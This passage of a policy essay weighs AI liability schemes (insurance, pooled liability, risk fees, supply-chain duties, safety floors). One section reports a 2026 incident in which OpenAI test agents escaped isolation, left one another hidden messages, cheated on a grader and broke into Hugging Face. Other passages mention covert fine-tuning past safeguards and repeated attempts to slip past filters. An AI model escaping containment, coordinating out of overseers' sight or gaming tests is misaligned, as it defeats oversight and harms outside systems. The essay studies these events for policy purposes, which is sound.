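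Trout proposes a narrow form of compulsory insurance based on these findings. It would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophes, with cover of perhaps $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude dangers they usually leave out, such as biological weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Trout thinks a broad rule requiring many AI firms to carry about $100 million of cover would achieve little, because insurers would sell cheap policies and wait to learn about the risk from claims.

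The market would not supply the larger policies without help. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, whereas cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. Above about $500 million, there might be no sellers. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers pool the risk if the developers refused.

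At a 10% rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million, which a company with Anthropic's $122 billion in cash could easily afford. But the policy would cover only 0.2% of a $1 trillion loss, so it would do almost nothing to close the gap between the developer's assets and the harm it could cause. Nearly all the benefit would have to come from what the insurer learned and what it made the developer change.

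In late 2025, however, Trout found that existing policies probably covered most small losses from AI, that insurers were adding more exclusions for AI, and that the economy was largely uninsured against AI catastrophes. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors about the limits of insurance, which suggests that catastrophes were still largely uninsured.

The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could judge a developer's safety, having studied how cyber insurers struggled to price the risks of individual companies. Trout concedes that this is a serious problem. An insurer could still refuse to cover a company that lacked a particular safeguard, or charge more as a developer's operations grew. Charging by size would discourage developers from doing too much of a risky activity, but it would not reward them for doing it carefully.

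Insurers also have more trouble with deliberate crimes than with accidents, and they have failed to foresee new dangers before, such as the September 11 attacks. Trout works at an AI insurer, so some enthusiasm for insurance is to be expected. But the study's conditions are so demanding that they also count against relying on most of the AI policies insurers would choose to sell.

### Making rivals pay the remainder

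Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that all frontier developers pay if one of them causes a catastrophe and can't cover the damages. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurance companies, in which a failed insurer's competitors help pay its policyholders. Each developer would pay a share based on how risky it was, calculated with a formula that might use its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

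Suppose five developers each have $200 billion and one causes a $1 trillion disaster. Under ordinary liability, the victims would collect at most $200 billion. Under Friedman's scheme, the other four would owe the remaining $800 billion, and the victims could in principle recover everything. For a $16 trillion pandemic, all five together could pay about 6% of the loss, and only if the catastrophe left the other four companies' assets intact.

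The scheme doesn't directly give the responsible developer any more reason to be careful, since it loses $200 billion either way. The extra deterrence has to come from its rivals, who now have $800 billion at stake in its behaviour. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices, commission outside audits and share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour. They would need to see one another's test results and be able to stop a reckless member. Antitrust law might block such cooperation, so Friedman suggests an explicit exemption.

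Friedman's formula is also crude. Two developers with the same computing power, model size and revenue would owe the same share even if one tested its models much more thoroughly. That weakens one of the incentives meant to limit moral hazard.

The simplest protection is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before anyone else pays. Friedman hesitates over this, because bankruptcy might destroy a company that was close to an important safety discovery, or put its technology in worse hands. Rival developers could instead start paying before the company runs out of money, and treat their payments as a loan. But a developer that expects its rivals to rescue it has less to fear from an accident.

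Pooling could also help the companies that already dominate the industry. If members wrote the safety conditions, they could make them expensive for newcomers to meet. A start-up with a 1% share of an $800 billion shortfall would owe $8 billion, which could bankrupt it for another member's mistake. The formula works against this advantage, since the biggest developers would carry the largest shares. A public authority could reduce the risk of favoring dominant companies by setting the entry conditions itself and limiting any antitrust exemption to safety.

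### Charging for the risk in advance

The government could collect money for a catastrophe before it happens. Under a scheme Trout proposed in 2024, developers would pay a fee for each training run that used more than a certain amount of computing power, and the government would act as the insurer of last resort. The fee would reflect the estimated chance and cost of various disasters. With the numbers from Weil's drug-trial example, a developer would pay $2 billion before training, whether or not an accident happened.

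The fee can therefore take effect before any warning accident. Because it works like a tax, it can discourage developers from taking even a risk of human extinction, after which no insurer could pay anyone. Trout would spend the revenue on safety research, with the largest public top-ups going to projects that many developers had chosen to support.

To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers. Respondents would give their own estimates and predict the others' answers. Under a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, they would earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. In theory, anyone who expects most others to answer honestly can expect to earn the most by doing the same. Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. The government could therefore ignore a developer's own answers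 when calculating that developer's fee, and make sure that independent experts were a large majority of respondents.

Experts can answer the survey honestly and still be wrong, and if most of them shared a mistaken belief about the danger, the fee would reflect it. Trout also criticises the American government's fees for nuclear indemnity, which depended on a plant's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to take care in any other respect. A fee based on the computing power used in training has much the same flaw, because a developer could lower it by training a smaller model but might get no reduction for better safeguards.

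In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) proposes that developers deposit money before they deploy a system and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The proposal is based on a model of two rivals racing to deploy a powerful AI system, which is safe with probability π. The winner pays I to deploy the system and gets a prize worth V if it is safe. If it is unsafe, both rivals lose D.

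A rival that holds back still suffers the disaster if the other one causes it. Since D affects both equally, it drops out of the decision whether to go first, and each rival is willing to deploy once V reaches I/π. For society, deployment is worthwhile only when V reaches

[I + 2(1 − π)D]/π.

Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and an unsafe system would cost each of two rivals $1 trillion. The rivals will race for any prize above $111 billion, although deployment is worthwhile for society only if the prize is at least $333 billion. With a prize of $111 billion, the winner expects to lose $100 billion overall, the same amount it would expect to lose if its rival deployed first.

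A deposit affects only the company that deploys, so its effect doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that the deposit should equal 2D, twice the cost of a global catastrophe, or $2 trillion here, but admits that no company could post that much. A smaller deposit would still help. One of $500 billion would raise the threshold from $111 billion to $167 billion.

Tan's formula, however, applies to a deposit that the company loses only if the system proves unsafe. Tan describes a deposit that the company loses for any uncertified deployment, even if no harm follows. A guaranteed loss deters more than a 10% chance of the same loss, so by the same reasoning a deposit of $200 billion would be enough in this example. The largest developers might conceivably raise that much. A company that expected to dominate the world economy by deploying might still give up the deposit to do so.

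Tan also argues that serious accidents won't slow such a race, because the prize for winning remains. This is a good reason not to rely on fear alone, but a weaker objection to Weil, since punitive damages would fall on the company that caused the accident and not on its rival. In Tan's own model, that kind of private cost makes a company more willing to wait.

### The dispute over tort law's place

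Most of these schemes need a regulator, even when their main purpose is to improve the incentives that liability creates. The table shows who would pay, when, and what the authorities would have to decide.

| Proposal | Who pays | When | What the authorities must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages | The company behind a smaller accident | After that accident | A court estimates the catastrophe that the company risked |
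| Minimum assets | The company, by holding enough capital | Before it starts | How much is enough, and who meets the requirement |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through premiums | Before release, then at each renewal | How much cover to require, from which insurers, and how to stop uninsured releases |
| Shared residual liability | The other frontier developers | After damages exceed what one can pay | Who belongs to the pool, each member's share, and when the others start paying |
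| Priced indemnity | The developer | Before each large training run | Which runs to charge, how costly each disaster would be, and whom to survey |
| Posted capital | The developer | Before deployment | The size of the deposit, and whether the system is safe |

Of these proposals, only punitive damages could work through the courts alone. Posted capital depends most on a regulator, because someone has to certify that a system is safe, which is the hardest task in any licensing scheme.

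Weil nevertheless wants to put tort law, the law under which injured people sue for damages, at the centre of AI policy. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give it an important but secondary role. They would use it to fill the gap until legislators pass adequate regulation and to support that regulation afterwards. If they had to choose, they would probably choose regulation.

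Part of the disagreement is about speed. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a case can take years or even decades, and that most cases settle before a court has clarified the law. Weil answers that a statute could announce strict liability and punitive damages before the first accident, rather than leaving judges to develop the law.

Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that judges and juries lack the technical knowledge to decide whether a developer took reasonable care, and that many of the experts who could advise them have close ties to the companies. Weil points out that under strict liability, courts don't have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. But to set punitive damages, they must estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened, which is even harder.

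They also disagree about nuclear power as a precedent. Van der Merwe and colleagues cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as an example of how legislators can reshape tort law. The act required American nuclear operators to carry insurance and limited their liability. Weil thinks it would be a bad model for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so society can reasonably relieve its owner of the largest losses. Nobody yet knows which rules would make a very capable AI system safe, and a developer that bears the whole risk has a reason to find out what would.

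This is the best argument for putting liability at the centre, but it depends on developers judging their own risks well. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies most eager to release a model may also be those that most underestimate its dangers. They would therefore require every developer of sufficiently powerful models to take certain precautions, whatever it believes about the risk.

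To counter overconfidence, Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with the required cover increasing with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only after persuading an insurer to cover it, or investors to put up enough capital instead. Weil admits that this is partly regulation. In practice it would be a licensing system in which insurers and investors made most of the decisions, but a public authority would still have to measure the capabilities, set the amount of cover and block releases that lacked it.

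Weil also accepts that some problems need other tools. Developers may be unable to defend their models against hackers working for a foreign government, so some security rules may be necessary. An open-weight release might help a foreign competitor catch up, which could push another developer into releasing something dangerous too early. No court would make the company that released the weights pay for the resulting harm.

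## Dividing responsibility along the AI supply chain

Damages, insurance requirements and safety rules have to apply to somebody. For the hospital's diagnostic system, that could be the developer of the underlying model, the medical software firm that fine-tuned it, the hospital, or all three.

### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the classic argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put the cost of an accident on the party that can prevent it most cheaply, the *least-cost avoider*.

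Suppose a flaw in the diagnostic system would cause $5 million of harm over the system's life. The software firm could remove the flaw by training on better scans, which would cost $1 million. The hospital could have a second radiologist check every result, at a cost of $3 million. The developer would have to retrain its whole model, which would cost $50 million. If the software firm is liable for the harm, it spends $1 million to avoid paying $5 million. If the hospital is liable, it hires the radiologist, and society spends $2 million more than necessary. If the developer is liable, it pays the claims because they cost less than retraining, and the system continues to miss tumours.

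Who is best placed to prevent a harm depends on the harm. A developer can correct a fault in its model once for thousands of products, whereas only a hospital can decide how far its radiologists rely on the system. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. Developers control training and release, product builders control what a system can access and when a person must approve its actions, and users control whether they deliberately misuse it. If a coding agent deletes a company's database, the model wrote the command, but the firm that built the agent decided whether the command could run without approval. Control shows who could have prevented the harm, but a court would still have to compare costs to determine who could have done so most cheaply.

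Courts sometimes reason this way. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) describes a 2021 California case in which an overseas seller shipped a defective hoverboard directly to an Amazon customer. The court held Amazon strictly liable, partly because it was "well situated to take cost-effective measures" against accidents.

Assigning liability to the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost works only if the threat of paying makes that party more careful. A person who misunderstands a product's risks won't use it more carefully just because the law makes them liable. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* therefore looks for the "cheapest deterrable cost avoider". For physical injuries, Logue thinks that party is on the business side of the supply chain, and would hold manufacturers and deployers liable whether or not they were at fault.

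### When contracts can move liability

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that the parties can often correct a badly placed duty themselves. Suppose the law makes the hospital pay for missed tumours. The hospital can offer the software firm $2 million to fix the flaw instead of spending $3 million on a second radiologist. If the fix costs the firm $1 million, each side gains $1 million. When bargaining costs little, and both sides know the risks and can pay for them, the firm will fix the flaw wherever the law puts liability, and the law only affects who bears the expense.

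Businesses often move liability with an *indemnity*, a promise to cover another party's losses. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers who faced copyright lawsuits over material from its AI software. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) argues that such a promise can attract customers and also commit Microsoft to taking more care. Customers can't see how hard Microsoft works to avoid infringement, but they know it will pay if it does too little. Williams and colleagues note that a developer's terms of service may instead require a downstream developer to cover the original developer's losses.

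A contract binds only the parties who sign it, however. If a start-up's AI agent crashes another company's website, that company had no chance to bargain over the agent's safeguards. The start-up and the developer of its model can agree on how to split any damages, but they gain nothing from precautions that benefit only strangers unless the law makes at least one of them pay for the harm.

Coase's bargain, in which the liable company pays another company to prevent the harm, may fail if the liable company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't afford to compensate the victims in full. Suppose a start-up owns $2 million and its AI agent has a 1% chance of doing $100 million of harm, so the expected harm is $1 million. The developer of the underlying model could remove the danger for $300,000. If only the start-up is liable, it expects to lose 1% of its assets, or $20,000, so it won't pay the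 developer $300,000 for the fix. The two companies are better off leaving most of the loss with the victims. If the developer is liable for whatever the start-up can't pay, the developer expects to owe $980,000, so it fixes the problem.

Unequal bargaining power is a subtler problem. In Coase's theory, a stronger party gets a better price, but the least-cost avoider still takes the precaution. That result depends on the parties bargaining, but software companies usually disclaim all liability in long standard terms that a small customer can only accept or refuse. Few customers read these terms, and fewer can judge what a promise of safety would be worth. The customer is then left with the liability, even if the developer could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

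### Whether contracts should replace lawsuits

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, would use contracts to govern most ordinary commercial risks. Ball expects software companies to lose some of their long-standing legal protection, because judges can extend liability to AI case by case without new legislation. Heavy liability could then slow American innovation.

Under Ball's scheme, AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate terms for each use, based on its estimated risk. A developer might promise a florist generous compensation if an agent went wrong, and offer a hospital much less. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance policies, and developers would have to publish basic information about their models' safety. In return, developers would be immune from tort claims. Business customers would know in advance what compensation they would receive,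 whereas lawsuits pay a few lucky plaintiffs a great deal and many others nothing. Ball doesn't think the scheme could handle catastrophes on its own.

The scheme suits two businesses that can each protect their own interests, which is also where Coase's argument works best. Bystanders are harder to accommodate. Ball would have the contracts provide compensation for them, but both negotiators would want to keep it low, so a legislature would have to set the amounts. Much of the system would then be regulation in effect. If the contracts left bystanders with nothing, the loss would fall on the people least able to prevent it.

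Ball is right that lawsuits are slow and expensive, but they are usually a heavier burden for an injured person than for a large developer. That is a reason to make courts cheaper rather than abolish the claim. A more modest version of Ball's idea would avoid these problems by letting injured third parties keep their right to sue, while the companies use contracts to divide the cost among themselves.

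### Why an upstream company might pay for its customer's harm

Economists have also asked when lenders, employers and manufacturers should pay for harm that somebody else did. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harm Caused by Consumers to Others*, found that users alone should be liable if they can pay. If users have limited assets and are otherwise alike, the best rule is *residual* liability, under which the manufacturer pays only what the user can't. The essay *Principles for product liability with application to AI* supports a similar rule, with gun makers as its main example.

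Residual liability has drawbacks when users differ. The manufacturer adds its expected payments to the price, so careful buyers may pay for harm caused by reckless ones. Hay and Spier find that holding only users liable can be better if the people who value the product most are unusually likely or unlikely to cause harm, or if some users are much richer than others.

In Hua and Spier's model, the upstream company can also screen its customers. A platform charges firms a fee for each interaction with its users. Some of the firms are harmful, and the platform can spend money to find and block them.

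In one example that fits the model, one firm in five is harmful. A safe firm gains $20 from each interaction and has a 10% chance of doing $100 of harm. A harmful firm gains $30 and has a 50% chance of doing the same harm. Society therefore gains $10 on average from a safe firm's interaction and loses $20 on average from a harmful firm's.

If the firms own nothing and the platform isn't liable, the platform charges $20, the most that a safe firm will pay. The harmful firms join too. The platform earns $20 from either kind, so it has no reason to look for the harmful ones.

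If the platform has to pay the full $100 whenever harm occurs, it loses $30 on each harmful interaction, since it collects a $20 fee and expects to pay $50. It will spend slightly too much on screening, because society loses only $20 on each of these interactions. The platform ignores the $10 that a harmful firm keeps after paying the fee. If the platform instead owes $80 for each harm, its loss matches society's $20, and it screens the right amount.

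If the firms can pay $60 of the $100 harm, the platform doesn't need to be liable. A harmful firm's expected damages wipe out its gain, while a safe firm still makes $14. The platform charges $14, and the harmful firms stay away. With these numbers, platform liability becomes unnecessary once firms can pay about a third of the harm.

A developer that sells access to a closed model resembles this platform. It charges many firms for each use, can't tell at first which of them are dangerous, and can pay to find out. Hua and Spier had companies such as Facebook and Amazon in mind, but a developer has even more control than those companies do, because it also makes the technology its customers use.

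The case for upstream liability is weaker when buyers understand the risks and can see how well a platform screens its sellers, because buyers will pay less on a platform that screens badly. By the same logic, developer liability matters less for a tool that could hurt only the developer's well-informed business customers than for an agent that could hurt strangers.

Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, is more cautious. In Zennyo's model, sellers invest less in making their products safer if the platform shares their liability. Requiring it to do so can help or hurt consumers, and is less likely to help when sellers cannot pay full damages. The requirement does more good if the platform can screen out such sellers. An upstream company's ability to screen its customers therefore matters as much as its wealth.

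*Liability regimes for AI* (Erdil, 2024) argues that if the people who cause harm could usually pay for it, the law should hold liable whoever can do most to prevent it, which is often the user. If they couldn't, liability should fall on the largest company in the chain, which could pass the cost on through prices, insurance requirements and refusals to sell. Requiring users to insure themselves wouldn't be enough, because a criminal can ignore the requirement. Erdil acknowledges that this rule favours large companies, since they can spread the risk over more customers. Erdil also thinks that most disagreement about AI liability comes from disagreement about how much harm a user could do.

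### When both sides can prevent the harm

Often no single party is the least-cost avoider. The developer of a medical model can make it more accurate, and the doctor who uses it can check its answers. De Chiara and colleagues study which of them should be liable.

In their model, a doctor chooses between a safe treatment and a riskier one that pays better but harms the patient if conditions are bad. An AI system advises the doctor but sometimes hallucinates, and then its advice is no better than a coin toss. The doctor can spend time checking the advice, which catches some of the hallucinations. The developer can spend money on accuracy, but the doctor can't see how much it has spent.

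If the doctor is liable, the doctor checks as much as is worthwhile. But the developer invests nothing in improving accuracy beyond that of the existing technology, because the doctor wouldn't notice an improvement before buying and so wouldn't pay more for it.

If the developer is liable whenever a doctor follows the system's advice, it invests in accuracy until the marginal cost reaches qH/2 for each doctor who relies on the system without checking, where q is the chance that conditions are bad and H is the harm. With a 20% chance of $1 million in harm, another percentage point of accuracy is worth $1,000 per doctor to the developer. If doctors check the advice and catch 60% of the hallucinations, it is worth only $400, so better checking can lead the developer to build a less accurate system.

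Developer liability also distorts the doctor's decisions. A doctor who can pass the blame to the developer tends to check the system too little and take too many risks. But a doctor who cares a lot about their reputation and doesn't expect to check the system may avoid it altogether, even though it would have been useful with proper supervision.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the user, here a doctor, should be liable only if human checking is essential. As AI becomes accurate enough not to need checking, liability should move to the developer. They also consider a rule that holds the doctor liable if the doctor did not check the AI's advice, and the developer liable otherwise. This rule further narrows the case for always holding the user liable, but it works only if courts can tell whether the doctor really checked.

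### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Safety rules raise a similar problem, because each company may do less if it expects the other to make up the difference. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse this as a game between the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist, a downstream developer that adapts the model for a particular field. The game has four steps:

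1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue. The developer gets a share δ.
3. The developer builds the model and brings its safety to a level β₀.
4. The specialist adapts the model and raises its safety to a final level β₁.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, customers pay r for each unit of final safety, and extra safety becomes more expensive as a company adds more of it. The two profits are

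developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²,

where c₀ and c₁ measure how costly safety is for each company.

The specialist moves last and, with no floors, adds (1 − δ)r/(2c₁) to whatever safety the developer has provided. The developer knows this and chooses β₀ = δr/(2c₀).

If c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, so each makes a profit of 0.1875.

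Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the 0.5 it had already reached. The developer can now invest nothing and rely on the law to make the specialist do all the work. The specialist accepts this because it still makes a tiny profit of 0.0049. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49.

The table compares this case with other floors under the same equal split. The rows with a floor on only the developer, or a floor of 1 on only the specialist, come from the model's formulas.

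| Floors | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A weaker floor can reduce safety by more than the drop from 0.5 to 0.49. With an equal split, the developer prefers to invest nothing whenever the specialist's floor is between 0.375 and 0.5, so a floor of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer ignores the floor and safety stays at 0.5.

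The first main theorem extends the example to any division of revenue that gives each company a share. For every such division, some safety floor imposed on the specialist alone makes the product less safe than having no rule. The harmful floor is always below the level of safety the companies would have chosen without a rule. A floor at or above that level can't make the product less safe, because the specialist has to meet it or leave the market.

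The companies might also renegotiate the split once they know about the floor. In their proof for the 0.49 case, Laufer and colleagues assume that the companies choose the split that maximizes their total profit. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and does half of the safety work, the specialist makes no profit, and safety still ends up at 0.49.

The second theorem shows that, starting from any such split, a regulator can increase both companies' profits by setting floors slightly above what each would have done, with the specialist's floor raised twice as much. In the example, floors of 0.5 and 1 double the product's safety and raise each company's profit from 0.1875 to 0.25.

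Companies may need a law to make them do something profitable because they can't rely on each other's promises. Suppose the developer promised to reach 0.5 and the specialist promised to reach 1. Once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist could earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25 by breaking its promise and stopping at 0.75. The developer's profit would then be only 0.125, less than it makes without any agreement. A developer that foresees this won't invest as much. Economists call the law a commitment device because it makes the specialist's promise believable. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

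A contract could do the same job if it specified a level of safety that a court could measure. In the model, this isn't possible because the companies can bargain only over revenue. In practice, firms can write some safety requirements into a contract, such as a test the product must pass, but not others.

The result also holds in some richer versions of the model. Laufer and colleagues simulated nearly 50,000 games in which the companies invest in both performance and safety, and again found that weak floors aimed mainly at the specialist could backfire. In an example with three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe.

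In the table, a floor of 1 on the specialist alone raises safety as much as the two floors together, so the model doesn't show that downstream companies should be left unregulated. But that floor divides the burden badly. The developer does only as much as it must to keep the specialist in business, and takes all the profit. A specialist with less money or a worse product would probably leave the market.

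Other assumptions matter more for AI. The model treats safety as a single number, so either company can make up for the other's shortfall. But a radiology firm can't easily fix a developer's poor training, and testing on patients' scans is no substitute for safeguards against biological weapons. The model also assumes that the regulator enforces the floors perfectly and at no cost, which no real regulator could do.

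In the model, nobody outside the two companies is harmed, and customers pay for every increase in safety. If a product mainly endangers strangers, customers will pay little to make it safer. In the example, the safety level the companies choose without rules falls in proportion to r, and so does the range of floors that backfire. A regulator trying to protect strangers would therefore be less likely to set a floor low enough to backfire.

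Laufer and colleagues don't test the model on data. The model gives regulators a reason to check what developers will do when a rule applies only to their customers, but they can't use it to estimate how large the effect will be.

### Firms that modify models

In Laufer and colleagues' model, a specialist can only make a product safer, but real downstream developers can also make it more dangerous. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface to act on harmful instructions. They also cite research on cheap techniques for improving a model after training, most of which raised test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. A model that was safe enough when its developer tested it may not be after such changes.

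Lawmakers could regulate the firms that modify AI models. A firm might have to register, test its modified model or show that it hasn't undermined the original developer's evidence of safety. The regulator could then act directly against a firm that created a danger, and well-meaning firms would know their legal obligations. But there are thousands of these firms, many of them small, and compliance could drive some out of business. Others might ignore the rules because they doubted anyone would check, and some wouldn't be able to find the danger themselves.

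A second option is to make the original developer limit the risk. It could verify its customers' identities, watch for suspicious fine-tuning, forbid certain changes, or leave a safety margin in its own tests to allow for later improvements. Many developers already do some of this, and the regulator would have far fewer companies to supervise. But the regulator couldn't act against the firm that made the dangerous change, and a developer might set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbade the parent to do. Developers also can't foresee every change, and they might protect themselves by banning useful modifications or spying on their customers. Many of the measures are impractical for open-weight models.

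The third option is to pass no new rules about modification. Instead, lawmakers could clarify how tort law applies to downstream developers, or a government could publish voluntary guidance. A downstream developer may find it easier than the original developer to foresee harm in its own field, which makes negligence law a better fit. Guidance lets a government try out requirements before making them compulsory, and courts may use it to decide what reasonable care means. But small firms may not follow voluntary guidance, and victims would still struggle to prove which company caused their injury.

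Williams and colleagues would start with guidance for both original and downstream developers. Any regulation of original developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. Governments should then watch for harm from modified models, and regulate some downstream developers if these measures prove inadequate. Williams and colleagues favor this gradual approach partly because they found surprisingly few verified cases of a modification causing real harm, though they point out that causation is hard to prove.

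They suggest three questions for deciding which firms to cover:

- Do the rules already apply to the original model?
- If so, did the firm intentionally or knowingly alter its safeguards in a significant way?
- If it didn't, does it have another reason to believe that its changes could have created an unacceptable risk?

A firm would be covered if the answer was yes to the first question and to at least one of the other two. Warning signs under the third question include an explicit warning from the original developer, a large improvement at tasks in a dangerous field, and heavy use of computing power. A covered firm would have to register and show either that it hadn't raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the danger.

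This test would leave out most ordinary products, probably including the hospital's diagnostic system. It also avoids the arrangement that backfires in Laufer and colleagues' model, because a downstream developer would have duties only if the original developer had them too. The test deals less well with accidental damage. A medical software firm that weakened a model's safeguards by training it on harmless data wouldn't have done so knowingly, and might have no reason to suspect a problem. Only the original developer could easily warn the firm, so the test depends on Williams and colleagues' other proposal, that original developers find out which changes are dangerous and tell their customers.

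## Why catastrophic risks favour rules on developers

A hospital can often prevent a missed tumour more cheaply than the company that trained its AI model. But catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or of damage far beyond ordinary accidents, has several features that shift the duty of prevention back towards the developer. Five main arguments support this shift, and each faces a serious objection.

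### Harm before any deployment

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws in software. The company left off the safeguards that protect its public products to measure the most the models could do. The agents ran in isolated environments without direct access to the internet, but they got out, and hundreds of them took part in breaking into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

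OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble back to May, when agents in training runs began leaving one another messages in shared software and found a way onto the internet. One team at the company noticed some of this late that month. The leaders who handled a resulting outage in early July didn't know how far the agents' activity had gone. They had the software rebuilt, which incidentally erased the messages, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents had set up a new message board.

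*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony by the president of the evaluation group METR that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. They obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and the company connected the two events the next day.

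The agents were cheating on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they had a universal cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. Most already had the right answers but expected the grader to check how they had found them. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so they gained nothing from the break-in.

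A rule on deployers would have applied to nobody. No customer was involved, and the model that did most of the damage was, according to OpenAI (2026), "never intended for public release". A lawmaker could call OpenAI the deployer of its own model, or treat security testing as a regulated use, but either rule would in effect regulate the developer. Requirements that begin when a company releases a model wouldn't have applied either.

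*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues more generally that a model may develop a tendency to deceive people during training, and that users have little ability to detect it later. Users may even be the victims, and it makes little sense to hold them responsible for a model that blackmails them.

Existing law may be enough for an incident of this size. At the same hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm mentioned negligence, product liability and consumer protection law as possible ways to hold companies accountable. An advocacy group had sued OpenAI the day before. Ohm still favoured new legislation because he expected a lot of confusing case law without it. The next agents to escape might also cause harm that no payment could put right.

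The objection that the break-in happened during a safety test is harder to answer. Measuring a model's most dangerous abilities often means turning off its safeguards, so a law that only required more tests could make such incidents more common. The July incident therefore supports rules on how developers contain and monitor their models, including during tests, more than it supports a bare duty to test before release. OpenAI has since promised stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its agents' written reasoning, all of which a regulator could require only from a developer.

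### One failure among a million users

If each of a million users has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10,000 loss, the expected total is $10,000, and nobody would pass a law about it. The same odds are alarming if the loss is a pandemic. When N users each have an independent chance p of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

If each of a million users independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. A safeguard in the model that cuts every user's chance to a tenth lowers the overall chance to about 10%.

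Rules on users can match that only if the most dangerous users obey them. Suppose 99% of the million users comply, and compliance removes their risk entirely. If the other 1% accounted for half of the original risk, the chance of a disaster is still 39%. A change to the model also affects the users who don't comply.

The same arithmetic makes the developer's task difficult, because its safeguards have to hold for every user. If a filter stops 99.9% of dangerous requests, someone who tries a thousand independent variations still has a 63% chance of getting one through. People also share methods that work. If there is a 20% chance that somebody publishes a trick that cancels the tenfold improvement for everyone, the overall chance of disaster is about 20% rather than 10%. The developer of a closed model can at least watch for persistent attackers and fix a weakness after it becomes public.

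The bigger problem is that nobody has measured p. If the true figure is one in a billion, a million users have only a 0.1% chance of producing a disaster, and the case for heavy regulation is much weaker. The users' risks also may not be independent, since a flaw in the model might have no effect for a year and then affect thousands of users in the same week. Disasters would then be rarer than the formula suggests, but larger. Deployers could do little about such a flaw except stop using the model, while the developer could repair it.

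### Users who ignore the rules

Rules on the use of AI depend on users having something to lose. A bank will document how its AI system scores loans because it could otherwise lose its licence, but a terrorist won't file an impact assessment. The threat of damages also does little to deter people who own nothing or don't expect to survive. Banning people from using AI to commit murder or fraud adds little, because these are crimes whatever tools the criminal uses.

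The developer of a closed model can intervene earlier. It can train the model to refuse, check who its customers are and close suspicious accounts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty controls that could operate while a model is running, and finds that companies already sell or use the basic technology for fifteen of them. That assessment assumes a cooperative company and a user of low or medium skill. None of the twenty is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

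Malicious users can also choose their supplier. If nine out of ten developers have excellent safeguards, these users will go to the tenth, which may be abroad or may give its model's weights away. This is a good reason to require safeguards from every developer instead of relying on voluntary ones, but one country's law can't bind them all.

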